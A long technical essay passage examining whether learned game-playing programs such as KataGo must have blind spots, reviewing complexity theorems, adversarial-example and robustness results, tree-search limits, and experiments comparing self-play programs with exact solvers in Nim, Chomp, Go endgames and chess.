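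Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a game by how fast the work of solving it grows with the board. Solving it means deciding, for any given position on an $n$-by-$n$ board, whether the player to move can force a win. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. In 1983 J. M. Robson proved that no fast method exists for Go under Japanese rules. He showed how to turn any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time into a Go position where the player can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. A fast, perfect Go player would therefore solve all of these problems fast, which is provably impossible for some of them.

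KataGo lost under different rules, though. Wang and colleagues used computer-Go rules that forbid any move that recreates an earlier board position. For such rules, according to the survey *Playing Games with Algorithms*, the only known result was a weaker one by Lichtenstein and Sipser, which rules out a fast method only if a widely believed conjecture is true. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) proves a much stronger result, that deciding who wins can take exponential memory. The ban on repetition makes the game harder because players must track which positions have been used, and there can be exponentially many. The theorem applies only when the input includes the game so far, compressed into a small circuit that indicates whether any given position has already occurred. Robson asked in 1984 whether the result holds without that history, and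 the question is still open.

These results hold regardless of training. If a program's network and its number of visits grow no faster than a power of $n$, the program is a fast method in the sense above, and on large enough boards it will get some positions wrong whatever it learned from. (Strictly, this covers a single program for all board sizes. A separate network for each size could in principle have different answers built in.)

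However, the theorems prove nothing about a single board size such as 19-by-19. A board of that size allows a finite number of situations, so a finite table could list the right move in each, and looking up a move would take a fixed amount of time. The table would be enormous, but a theory of growing boards does not distinguish it from a short, clever program. Some smaller games have exact solutions that fit on a computer, so a finite program does not have to make mistakes. KataGo almost certainly does not play 19-by-19 Go perfectly, but Robson's theorem does not prove this.

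Even on growing boards, the theorems guarantee only that errors exist somewhere. The positions in the proofs are built like circuits from specially arranged groups of stones. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein, who proved the corresponding result for chess, remarked that players would probably struggle to reach their positions from any reasonable start. Bläser and Czerner made sure that legal play can reach theirs. But legal play includes games in which both sides cooperate to build the circuit, and an opponent facing KataGo chooses only half the moves.

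The theory also fits poorly with the blind spot that Wang and colleagues found. Counting the liberties of a ring takes little computation. A simple routine can do it by following the stones and marking those it has already visited, and amateurs do it by eye. KataGo still gets the answer wrong, so the intractability of perfect play cannot explain the error. At most, it explains why a network has to rely on approximations at all.

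Ladders, running sequences of capture threats, show the reverse. Crâşmaru and Tromp proved that deciding whether a ladder succeeds becomes intractable as the board grows, given the same conjecture as before. Ladders used to be a widespread weakness of Go programs. KataGo's network receives a hand-designed input that marks the stones a ladder can capture, and opponents can no longer use ladders to beat it consistently. A weakness can therefore be easy to fix on a real board even when the general problem is intractable, and a program can play millions of games without learning to solve an easy problem.

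### Errors that are close to everything

Supporters of the bounded-agent explanation can cite image classifiers as evidence for the reach premise. Researchers showed in 2013 that a change to an image too small for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier mislabel it. These altered images are called adversarial examples, and several theorems show that under certain conditions no classifier can avoid them.

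Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network on a very simple task, telling which of two concentric spheres a point is on. The spheres had radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Yet from a typical point on the inner sphere, an attacker who stayed on that sphere had to move only 0.18 to reach a point the network got wrong. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart.

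They also proved a bound that applies to every model with an accuracy of at least one half. Let $E$ be the set of points on the inner sphere that the model gets wrong, $p$ its accuracy there, $n$ the number of dimensions and $d(E)$ the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. Then

$$d(E)\le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies below. In 500 dimensions, a model that errs on 1 per cent of points can keep its errors at an average distance of about 0.10 at best. Making the errors ten thousand times rarer only increases that to about 0.21. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point one takes as the pole. Even if a model's errors all sit in a cap around one pole, a cap with a noticeable share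 of the surface extends almost to the equator, and so comes close to nearly everything.

The same experiments show that gaps can come from too little data or too little capacity, which mirrors the dispute about KataGo on a small scale. Gilmer and colleagues built a second network, better suited to the task, which makes no errors if all of its 500 internal coefficients lie in the right range. With a constant supply of new training points, it learned a perfect solution. With only a million training points, most of the coefficients came out wrong, although the estimated error rate was far below one in a billion. They also trained a network of this type in 2,000 dimensions with half the size that a perfect solution requires, so no amount of data could have removed its errors.

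The sphere theorem would apply to Go only if an opponent could move the game a short distance in any direction. But the opponent adds one stone at a time, the victim replies, and stones stay put unless someone captures them. Against a deterministic victim, an opponent with 200 options on each of 100 turns has $200^{100}$, or about $10^{230}$, games to choose from, but the victim's replies decide where those games lead. A version of the theorem for Go would have to show that the opponent can reach every large enough set of misjudged positions whatever the victim replies, and this cannot be true in general. For example, there are vast numbers of positions in which the victim has filled in its own territory until its groups died. The victim may misjudge them all, but the opponent cannot reach them if the victim is a strong program, because a strong program never plays the moves that lead there.

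Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved similar bounds for more realistic images. One of them covers attacks that change only a few pixels, which is the nearest equivalent to placing stones. Take images with $n$ pixels, and a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of all possible inputs. Let $U$ be the highest density of that class, where 1 means that its images are spread evenly over all possibilities. Then with probability at least

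$$1-2U\,e^{-k^2/n},$$

a random image from the class is either misclassified already or becomes so after changes to at most $k$ pixels. If one treats the 361 points of a Go board as pixels and assumes evenly spread positions ($U=1$), changing 33 points is enough for nine positions in ten. But positions from real play are nowhere near evenly spread. If $U$ were $10^{50}$, the same guarantee would require changing 207 points, more than half the board.

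Another, more basic problem is that one extra stone can change who is winning a Go game, so a program that changes its evaluation in response may be right. By contrast, an image classifier that switches its answer from ox to traffic light when a few pixels change has made a mistake, because the image still shows an ox.

Geometry probably isn't the whole explanation even for images. For pictures of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set containing 1 per cent of the images at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. The errors of an ordinary network, which got 0.7 per cent of images wrong, were at an average distance of only 1.3, about five times closer than they had to be. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) also concludes, from measurements on real image sets, that this kind of geometry is not the only reason classifiers are vulnerable. *Adversarial Examples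 Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in a small part of the space of possible inputs, which may well be true of real images. Recent work has not changed this much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still concludes that the sphere bound likely does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) extends the approach to the type of network KataGo uses, but only with random weights.

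Shafahi and colleagues call the question of inevitability "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and the definition of a small change. In a game, the rules and the victim's replies determine what the attacker can change, and these theorems account for neither.

### Too few parameters or too little computation

The geometric theorems hold for classifiers of any size, so they do little for the claim that *limited* size leaves gaps. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, do connect robustness to size. Suppose a model with $p$ adjustable parameters fits $n$ examples, each described by $d$ numbers, and let $L$ be the fastest rate at which its output changes as the input moves. Then with high probability

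$$L\ge\tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the labels, $\epsilon$ is how far the model's training error lies below that noise, and $\tilde\Omega$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the examples, but a smooth fit takes about $nd$. A smaller model has to be steep somewhere, so that a small change in the input can have a large effect. Bubeck and Sellke speculate that this is why nobody had yet trained a good robust classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. By their estimate it would need at least $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, and the networks that people had trained for the purpose had at most $10^9$.

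The theorem assumes that the inputs are spread out somewhat like points on a sphere, or like a mixture of such sets. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that without this assumption, a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work has extended the law to many other ways of measuring error, but one bound for general data grows only like $n^{1/d}$. For a billion examples ($n$) described by 361 numbers each ($d$), $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.06.

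The theorem also assumes that the model fits the noise in its labels, and Bubeck and Sellke note that the conclusion might not hold if training stops earlier. KataGo's labels are noisy, since the same position can lead to a win in one game and a loss in another. But its network learns from a constant stream of new games and gains little from memorising each result.

Even if the assumptions held, steepness would not be a fault in a Go program. One stone can decide whether a group of fifty stones lives or dies, so a perfect evaluator would have to be extremely steep. The law would apply to Go only if it limited how well a small network can learn the right abrupt changes, and it does not.

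Research on the inside of neural networks offers a better account of how small size could cause errors. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then overlap, so activating one of them slightly activates others. If $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $f_i$ its direction, feature $j$ receives a false signal of

$$\sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,\langle f_i,f_j\rangle.$$

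On ordinary inputs, few features are active and the sum of their contributions is small. An attacker can activate many features that all shift the sum in the same direction, and fifty contributions of 0.01 each add up to 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them against attacks reduced superposition. They also found indirect signs that such training reduces superposition in a real image network. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), all 1,000 attacks on a toy network without superposition failed. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that networks trained against attacks consistently drop more features.

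The bounded-agent explanation depends on this trade-off, in which a network of a given size can represent more things only by becoming more fragile. To exploit that fragility in Go, an opponent would have to use legal moves to create a position that activates many unrelated features at once, while the victim resists. The ring does not seem to work this way, since a single recognisable shape causes the error and breaking the shape removes it. The patterns that Morse suspects, which people would find harder to understand, might fit better.

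Limited computation during training could also leave gaps. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, constructed a task for which an ordinary classifier is easy to learn. A modest number of examples also contains enough information to identify a robust classifier. But a learner that uses the data only through averages, as most standard methods for training networks do, would need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions to find it. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, later proved a similar result under a standard cryptographic assumption, for a task whose robust classifier tolerates changes about as large as the examples themselves.

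This is the clearest theoretical case of a gap that more data of the same kind would not close in practice. It would apply to Go only if the values of the positions an opponent can force were as hard to learn as the constructed task. The values of the ring positions are not that hard to learn, since the adversary's much smaller network learned to judge them. The learner in these theorems also has only examples, whereas a Go program has the rules and can use them to calculate ahead.

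### What it costs to find an error

A program could have errors that an opponent can force and still be safe in practice. Imagine a Go program that plays perfectly, except that it resigns if the opponent's first ten moves match a secret list. Measured by wins and losses, it is maximally exploitable, because an opponent who knows the list can always win. But an attacker who can only try out sequences, with 200 options per move, would have $200^{10}$, or about $10^{23}$, sequences to try, while KataGo's whole training took about 57 million games.

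Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, proved that a classifier can have adversarial examples that an attacker with realistic computing power cannot produce. They start with any classifier that has adversarial examples and attach a digital signature to each input. Anybody can check the signature, but only someone with a secret key can feasibly produce one. The new classifier rejects inputs with invalid signatures, so an attacker who alters an input must also forge a signature for the altered version. An attacker with unlimited computation can do this, so the adversarial examples still exist. A realistic attacker cannot, short of breaking standard cryptography. In another version, the classifier has to answer every time. An unlimited attacker can make its answers worthless, but a realistic one almost never succeeds.

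Garg and colleagues cite a proof by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody that attackers can find adversarial examples efficiently if the parts of an input vary independently and the attacker can change a small share of them.

So the number of errors is a poor guide to how much work an attack takes. It matters more whether an attacker can tell when they are getting closer. An attacker gets no such hint from the secret list, because nine correct moves have the same effect as none. The ring adversary got plenty of feedback, because it trained against weaker versions of KataGo first and could learn something useful even from games it lost. Limited size and computation do not imply that every error will give an attacker this much feedback.

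### Whether the supply runs out

The claim that gaps persist is about what happens over many rounds, as attackers find a weakness, developers train against it and attackers look for another. Game theorists study an idealised version of this process called the double oracle algorithm. Each player keeps a list of strategies. In every round, the algorithm computes an equilibrium between the two lists, and each player then adds a best reply to the other's equilibrium strategy. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, point out that this must eventually end, because a finite game has finitely many strategies. In practice, the algorithm usually reaches strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games.

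But they also prove that it can take exponentially long. In one of their games, both players choose a number below $n$. The higher number wins one point, or two points if it is higher by exactly one. A player who chooses the highest number allowed cannot be beaten. If both players start low, the best reply is never more than one above the highest number on either player's list, so each round of attack and repair raises that number by at most one. When the players choose numbers of 20 binary digits, one digit at a time, they may need about a million rounds to reach the simple strategy of always choosing the highest number.

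*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method of repair can cause such delays. For any rule that selects what to train against using only the results between strategies already on the list, and for every $N$, there is a game with $N$ strategies in which the rule either fails or has to add them all. Yet these games can be chosen so that a rule with access to all the payoffs needs at most two more rounds than the number of strategies in the solution. Nobody has all the payoffs for Go, but a long run of successful attacks might still mean only that the developers' way of patching is inefficient.

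These theorems let players keep everything on their lists, but a network of limited size may forget. In the LessWrong discussion where Wu explained the ring, another commenter imagined a network that cannot recognise rings in general. An attacker builds rings in the top left corner until the network learns to guard against them there. The attacker then switches to the top right, the network learns to guard that corner but forgets the first lesson, and the cycle repeats forever. Such a network would keep its gaps whatever data it trained on. But this example assumes that the network cannot learn the general rule, which nobody has shown of KataGo.

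### Search as a reply

The same commenter dismissed the sphere theorem as irrelevant to KataGo because the theorem is about a fixed function, whereas KataGo uses tree search to improve its policy during play. The commenter argued that, with enough visits, the search finds the right move whatever move the network rates highest at first.

This is partly right. A classifier applies its parameters once to each input, while a program with search applies them thousands of times per move and can compute something far more complicated. A bound that counts only parameters, like that of Bubeck and Sellke, therefore does not directly limit a program with search. But a program that uses 4,096 visits for every move still has one fixed way of playing, apart from some randomness, and an attacker can study it. The complexity results also apply to such a program, because they limit total computation, including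 search.

Getting close to the limit can also take a very long search. In the selection rule given earlier, an unexplored move gets a bonus of roughly $\alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\sqrt{S(x)}$. Suppose the network gives the right move a probability of 0.0001, and the move's initial value estimate is 0.5 below the favourite's. With $\alpha=1$, the search first tries the move when $0.0001\sqrt{S(x)}$ exceeds 0.5, which takes about 25 million positions. That first visit adds only one more estimate from the same network. If the refutation is several moves deep and the network gives each of them a low probability, the search faces the same obstacle at every step.

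Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, proved how bad this can get. In their example, the program faces up to $D$ choices between stopping and going on. Stopping at once pays $1-1/D$, and each later stop pays $1/D$ less than the one before. Going on to the very end pays 1, the best result. The search finds worse and worse results the further it goes, so it spends nearly all its time near the start. If the network gives both options equal probability, AlphaZero's rule needs at least

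$$2^{\,2^{\lfloor D-1-2\log_2(cD)\rfloor}}$$

steps to reach the end for the first time, where $c$ sets the size of the bonus. For $D=20$ and $c=2$, that is more than $10^{77}$ steps, while simply listing every sequence of 20 choices takes about a million. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, describe delays at least as bad for UCT, an older search method. Even UCT's claim to find the best move in the long run rested on an assumption that *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) considers unlikely to hold in general.

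These are worst cases. When the network favours good moves, search works quickly, which is why KataGo needs only hundreds of visits per move to outplay people. But a blind spot is a place where the network is badly wrong, and attackers look for worst cases on purpose. The ring adversary still won 72 per cent of its games when KataGo used ten million visits per move. Search does limit the argument to some errors, because it corrects those that moderate lookahead can expose. An attacker has to find errors whose consequences appear only many moves later, or that the network repeats throughout the search tree.

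### The version that survives

Some finite agents have no blind spots, and nobody has proved that all agents have them even among those that play 19-by-19 Go. A weaker claim is still defensible, but it depends on how hard the task is and what resources the attacker has.

A simple model makes it precise. Suppose that an opponent can force a very large number $K$ of different kinds of situation, each of which takes some separate knowledge to handle. After training with an amount of computation $D$, the agent misjudges a fraction $e$ of them. An attacker who tests kinds at random, at a cost of $c$ each, expects to spend about $c/e$ before finding one that works. If $e$ falls in proportion to $D^{-a}$ for some constant $a$, the cost of an attack relative to the cost of training changes as

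$$\frac{c/e}{D}\;\propto\;D^{\,a-1}.$$

If $a$ is between 0 and 1, more training increases the compute needed for an attack but reduces it as a share of the agent's training compute. Suppose an attack takes 10 per cent of the agent's training compute, and training is then increased a hundredfold. With $a=0.5$, errors become ten times rarer and an attack takes ten times as much compute as before, which is now 1 per cent of the agent's training compute. With $a=2$, an attack takes ten times as much compute as training the agent.

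The model is crude because it ignores that errors come in clusters, that a good attacker follows hints instead of guessing, and that a repair in one place may cause an error elsewhere. But it shows what must be true for each explanation to hold. If the bounded-agent explanation is right, hard tasks have so many kinds of situation that $Ke$, the number the agent still misjudges, stays well above 1, and $a$ stays below 1 for every feasible choice of data. If the self-play explanation is right, broader data would raise $a$ above 1, or reduce $e$ so much at once that hardly any attacker would have the resources for the search.

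No theorem gives the value of $a$ for Go, but theory makes the bounded-agent explanation plausible for tasks in which the situations an opponent can force far outnumber what the agent can learn one by one, few general rules cover them, and an attacker can tell when an attempt is getting closer. Whether an attacker finds the gaps then depends on their budget. An attacker with a fixed budget will eventually find nothing if $a$ is above zero, while one whose budget grows in step with the agent's can keep finding blind spots as long as $a$ stays below 1 and any remain.

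## How learned programs compare with perfect play

Researchers can work out the right move exactly for some games and for parts of many others. They can then check a learned program's moves one at a time, without training an attacker, and see how the number of errors changes with more training or search. This is good evidence about errors, but weaker evidence about whether an opponent could steer the program into them.

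### Finite programs with no useful gap

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved checkers in 2007, producing a finite program with no exploitable gaps. Perfect play ends in a draw, and the program can always get at least a draw. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling and colleagues, 2015) presents a nearly unexploitable strategy for two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. Even an opponent who exploited it as fully as possible would win, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, which is too little to distinguish from luck in a lifetime of play.

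Bowling and colleagues used a method related to self-play. Their program improved a strategy by setting it against itself, but on every pass it went through all of the game's more than ten trillion decisions and stored an answer for each. It didn't have to generalise and never skipped a rare situation, which shows that learning from one's own play does not have to leave gaps.

Some games can be played perfectly without a table of answers for every position. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, had a language model write out every weight of small game-playing networks, without training them. Nim has a short, exact rule for perfect play, and the network for it was perfect. For two chess endgames, the only exact network stored an answer for every position. More compact networks succeeded in just 0.57 and 9.13 per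 cent of full games.

Nim is a difficult case for the bounded-agent explanation, because an exact rule for perfect play fits in a small network but is very hard to learn through training.

### The rule of Nim

In Nim, players take turns removing counters from heaps. A player may take any number of counters, but only from one heap at a time, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the right move, write the heap sizes in binary and count the ones in each column. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

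| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The nim-sum has a 1 for each column with an odd number of ones and a 0 for each column with an even number. Here it is 1011 in binary, or 11. If the nim-sum is 0, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise that player can win by making it 0. The only way to do so here is to take 7 counters from the heap of 9, which leaves 2, or 0010 in binary. Every column then has an even number of ones.

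The rule works because a move changes exactly one heap, so when every column is even, any move makes at least one column odd. The player who left the columns even can always make them all even again on the next turn. An empty table has only even columns, so this player takes the last counter.

### Why parity is hard to learn from examples

Finding the nim-sum means working out parity, which is whether a string of binary digits has an odd or an even number of ones. Parity is easy to compute but unusually hard to learn, because part of the input gives no information about the answer. Seeing 99 of 100 random digits doesn't help someone guess their parity, whereas seeing three quarters of a Go board is often enough to guess who is ahead. Zhou and Riis point out in *Impartial Games* (2022) that hiding a small part of a Nim position can likewise make it impossible to judge.

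A network learns by many small adjustments, each in the direction that reduces its error fastest. This only helps if the direction depends on which rule is correct. Zhou and Riis (2023), in *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels*, cite a proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that for parity it hardly does. If all strings of $n$ digits are equally likely, the direction varies from one possible rule to another by at most

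$$\mathrm{Var}\le\frac{C}{2^n},$$

where $C$ is a constant for a given network. For 30 digits that is about a billionth of $C$. In Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' own experiments, the network did no better than guessing at that length.

Other kinds of data help more. In a problem OpenAI posed to researchers, a network that read digits one at a time failed to learn parity from 100,000 random 50-digit strings. It succeeded when the lengths varied between 1 and 50, probably because it could learn the rule from the short strings first.

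Self-play provides a similar range of positions from easy to hard, since every game of Nim ends with only a few counters left. But it also mislabels some positions, because training records a winning position as lost if the player later blunders and loses.

Zhou and Riis simulated this without a game. They trained a network on strings of mixed difficulty, made some of the answers wrong, and reduced the share of wrong answers as the network improved. With 20 digits, the network learned parity even when 45 per cent of the answers were wrong at the start. With 100 digits, starting with more than about 5 per cent wrong could prevent it from learning. Even when every answer was right, more training runs failed as the strings got longer. Parity is therefore hard to learn even under ordinary supervised training, which counts against blaming self-play alone, though the errors that self-play introduces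 probably make it much harder.

Network size is probably not the obstacle here, since a network with only 16 units learned parity perfectly on 20 digits. However, Riis (2024) proves in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* that a restricted class of shallow networks with limited precision cannot compute parity on arbitrarily large inputs. A network of this class that receives only the current position therefore can't play perfect Nim on every board size. If it also receives the previous position, and that position had a nim-sum of 0, it only has to undo the opponent's change. Consistent with this, in an experiment on the web page *NIM*, a network given one position tended to stay near chance, while one given two could learn.

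### What self-play learned about Nim

Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs by self-play on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, with initial sizes of 1, 3, 5 and so on. They then compared the networks' outputs with the exact rule for perfect play.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Search steps per move | Accuracy of the value network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | a little over 60% |
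| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50%, the same as guessing |

With seven heaps, the policy network's top-ranked move was correct barely more often than a random move would be. The networks were small and the training runs were short. Zhou and Riis do not claim to have shown that AlphaZero's method could never master the game, although they report that changing the training settings helped little.

A program can master a game at two levels. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent. An expert finds the right move in every position that legal play can reach. Suppose a game of Nim starts with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. The first player wins by taking the whole heap of 2, because every later move removes one counter and an even number are left, so the first player also takes the last one. A champion can memorise that one move. An expert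 has to know whether the number of remaining heaps is odd or even, whatever moves came before.

The distinction matters for measuring blind spots because a champion has zero exploitability, however many positions it misjudges. The accuracy figures in the table measure expertise. Champion-level play was tested only by rating the program against earlier versions of itself. That rating rose quickly with five heaps and levelled off with seven.

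In the position worked out above, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the five-heap network gave a probability of 97.4 per cent to taking 8 counters from the heap of 9. That move loses, and the only winning move is to take 7. More than four million search steps did not correct the error. The percentages that Zhou and Riis report imply that the search tried the winning move once in its first 65,536 steps and about nine times in all. The theory of tree search predicts this problem with low-probability moves.

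The position is one move from the start of the game, so any opponent who goes first can reach it by taking two counters from the heap of 7. The opponent gains nothing by this, because the first player can already force a win by taking the whole heap of 9. Taking two counters gives up that forced win, and the program's error then restores it. When the program goes first, its network puts 97.9 per cent on the right opening move. An opponent can therefore lead the program into a gross error without making it any more exploitable from the starting position.

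Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to find out whether self-play or the network caused the errors. First they replaced the five-heap networks with tables that stored a separate entry for each position, and kept the rest of the training the same. The tables reached about 80 per cent accuracy, which was roughly twice the network's accuracy at choosing moves but little different from it at judging who was winning. This favours the bounded-agent explanation, at least for move choice, because a learner that did not have to generalise chose moves better after the same self-play. But about a fifth of the tables' entries were still wrong, so the training games had not taught the right answer for every position.

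The second experiment changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, which makes a player's counters last as long as possible. The network learned this within ten rounds of training. Zhou and Riis conclude that parity is the main obstacle in ordinary Nim. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but the new game is much easier in every respect, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of parity very well.

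### Adding correct answers to self-play

A more direct test is to keep self-play but improve what the program learns from it. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with everything below and to its right. The player who takes the top-left square loses. One version of the program learned in the usual way. The other used the same search and the same kind of self-play, but also trained on correct moves from an exact solver. The table shows their results in 60 games against themselves.

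| Game | Perfect games, ordinary | Perfect games, with solver | Correct moves, ordinary | Correct moves, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 0 | 34 | 60.9% | 94.8% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 0 | 60 | 47.4% | 100% |
| Connect Four | 0 | 0 | 78.5% | 84.9% |

On the larger Chomp board, better training data turned a program that never played a perfect game into one that always did. Since the network was already capable of perfect play, this is good evidence that ordinary self-play was what held the program back there, which favours the self-play explanation. Showing the network earlier positions, as Riis suggests for Nim, did not help. On square boards, where the first player can win by leaving two equal arms and then copying the opponent, the ordinary program played perfectly in the games that Kong and colleagues examined. So self-play can find an exact rule if the rule is simple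 enough.

The improved program was still not an expert. It chose a correct move in 29 of 35 random positions from the 10-by-11 board. In Connect Four, it made at least one mistake in every game, even with the solver's help. Some of these mistakes may only have delayed a win, because the solver's scores reward faster wins. The Connect Four results still give the bounded-agent explanation some support, because correct answers did not bring the program to perfect play, although a larger network or more answers might have.

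### KataGo against an exact endgame solver

Nobody can solve a full game of 19-by-19 Go, but some endgames break up into small regions that do not affect each other. An exact solver can analyse each region separately and then work out where to play first. The method generalises the theory of Nim, with regions in place of heaps. Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe composed 22 difficult endgames of this kind, in which White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. Berlekamp once set up such an endgame against a Japanese champion and won, then changed sides and won again.

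In *Analyzing KataGo*, Husna (2024) tested KataGo on these puzzles and on a version of each with the regions more clearly separated. She also used the solver to generate 126 positions by playing out nine of the puzzles perfectly, and 371 more from simplified versions of one large puzzle. The table gives the share of positions in which KataGo chose a winning move, averaged over five runs.

| Positions | Weak network, no search | Weak network, 100 visits | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 visits |
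|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles (22) | 40% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Separated puzzles (22) | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games (126) | 78.4% | 84% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified positions (371) | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The scores in the bottom two rows are high partly because the positions are easier. Many of them have four to ten winning moves, while most of the puzzles have only one or two.

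More search helped the strong network at first, but mistakes began to rise again as Husna increased it towards 102,400 visits. In one puzzle with 29 regions, KataGo found a winning move at about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. In another, it never found the only winning move, even with more than 200,000 visits. It often gave winning and losing moves about the same estimates.

Husna then had KataGo, a network far beyond human strength, play White against the solver from 120 of the perfect-game positions, all of them winning for White. KataGo won 109 (90.8 per cent) and lost the other 11, while the solver won all 120 when it played White. KataGo also won all 333 games that started from the simplified positions. The thesis reports that KataGo used 100 visits per move in these games, but *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025), the shorter version, reports 500.

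Some of these endgames were quite simple. KataGo had particular trouble with long corridors, narrow strips of empty points whose values differ only slightly, and it often preferred a small capture that was worth a little less. This supports the claim that errors remain after enormous amounts of training, but it does little to decide between the explanations. Self-play would rarely produce such artificial positions, but the network may also be poorly suited to learning the kind of calculation done by a solver that divides the board into regions. The errors are also tiny compared with losing a whole ring of stones.

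### Leela Chess Zero against endgame tables

Chess endgames allow a much larger test. Endgame tablebases list the exact outcome of every position with up to seven pieces on the board. Haque, Wei and Müller, in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared them with the moves of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, in every non-trivial position with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into something less or a draw into a loss. Across the six four-piece endgames, which together have about 20.6 million positions, the error rates were:

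| | No search | 400 search steps |
|---|---|---|
| Early network | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong network | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The early network had gone through only 60 updates from random play. The strong one, with search, made 714 mistakes, roughly one in every 29,000 positions, and none in positions with three pieces. Searching for up to 1,600 steps usually reduced the errors further. In the cases Haque and colleagues studied closely, a deep enough search found the right move, though one case took about 12,000 steps.

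For a task of this size, ordinary self-play came very close to perfect play, and the errors showed no obvious sign of levelling off, which counts somewhat against a strong form of the bounded-agent explanation. Haque and colleagues do not compare how much computation it took to train the two networks, so the fall in errors can't be used to estimate the exponent $a$, which measures how fast errors shrink as training grows. However, Husna and Müller report that some five-piece endgames were still far too hard for the strongest network, even combined with deep search.

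The remaining errors were also more common in rarer kinds of position, as the self-play explanation predicts. In the endgame of queen against rook, Haque and colleagues grouped positions by the number of moves to the decisive outcome, and the network made more errors in the groups with fewer positions. Only 3.4 per cent of the positions in this endgame are draws, and without search the strong network's error rate was 2.01 per cent on draws and 0.15 per cent on wins. However, the researchers counted positions in the tables, not in the training games.

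Full games contain worse failures. Zhou and Riis describe a game in which Leela Chess Zero, playing against the conventional program Stockfish, missed a forced checkmate in five moves and still failed to find it after more than a million search steps. A conventional search would normally find such a mate almost at once.

Programs that predate AlphaZero also made errors of this kind. Before John Romein and Henri Bal solved the board game Awari in 2002, people thought the two best programs were almost perfect. According to Husna and Müller, the programs turned out to have played a correct move in only 82 and 87 per cent of cases.

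### KataGo's revised opening books

KataGo's developers publish opening books for the 9-by-9 board, which are huge collections of positions evaluated with much deeper searches than an ordinary game would allow. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a revision with about 70 per cent more data than the 2024 version. Most openings rated as draws in the old books kept that rating. Some evaluations of lesser moves changed greatly, and many deep positions flipped from winning to losing. At least one move that had looked bad became a possible draw.

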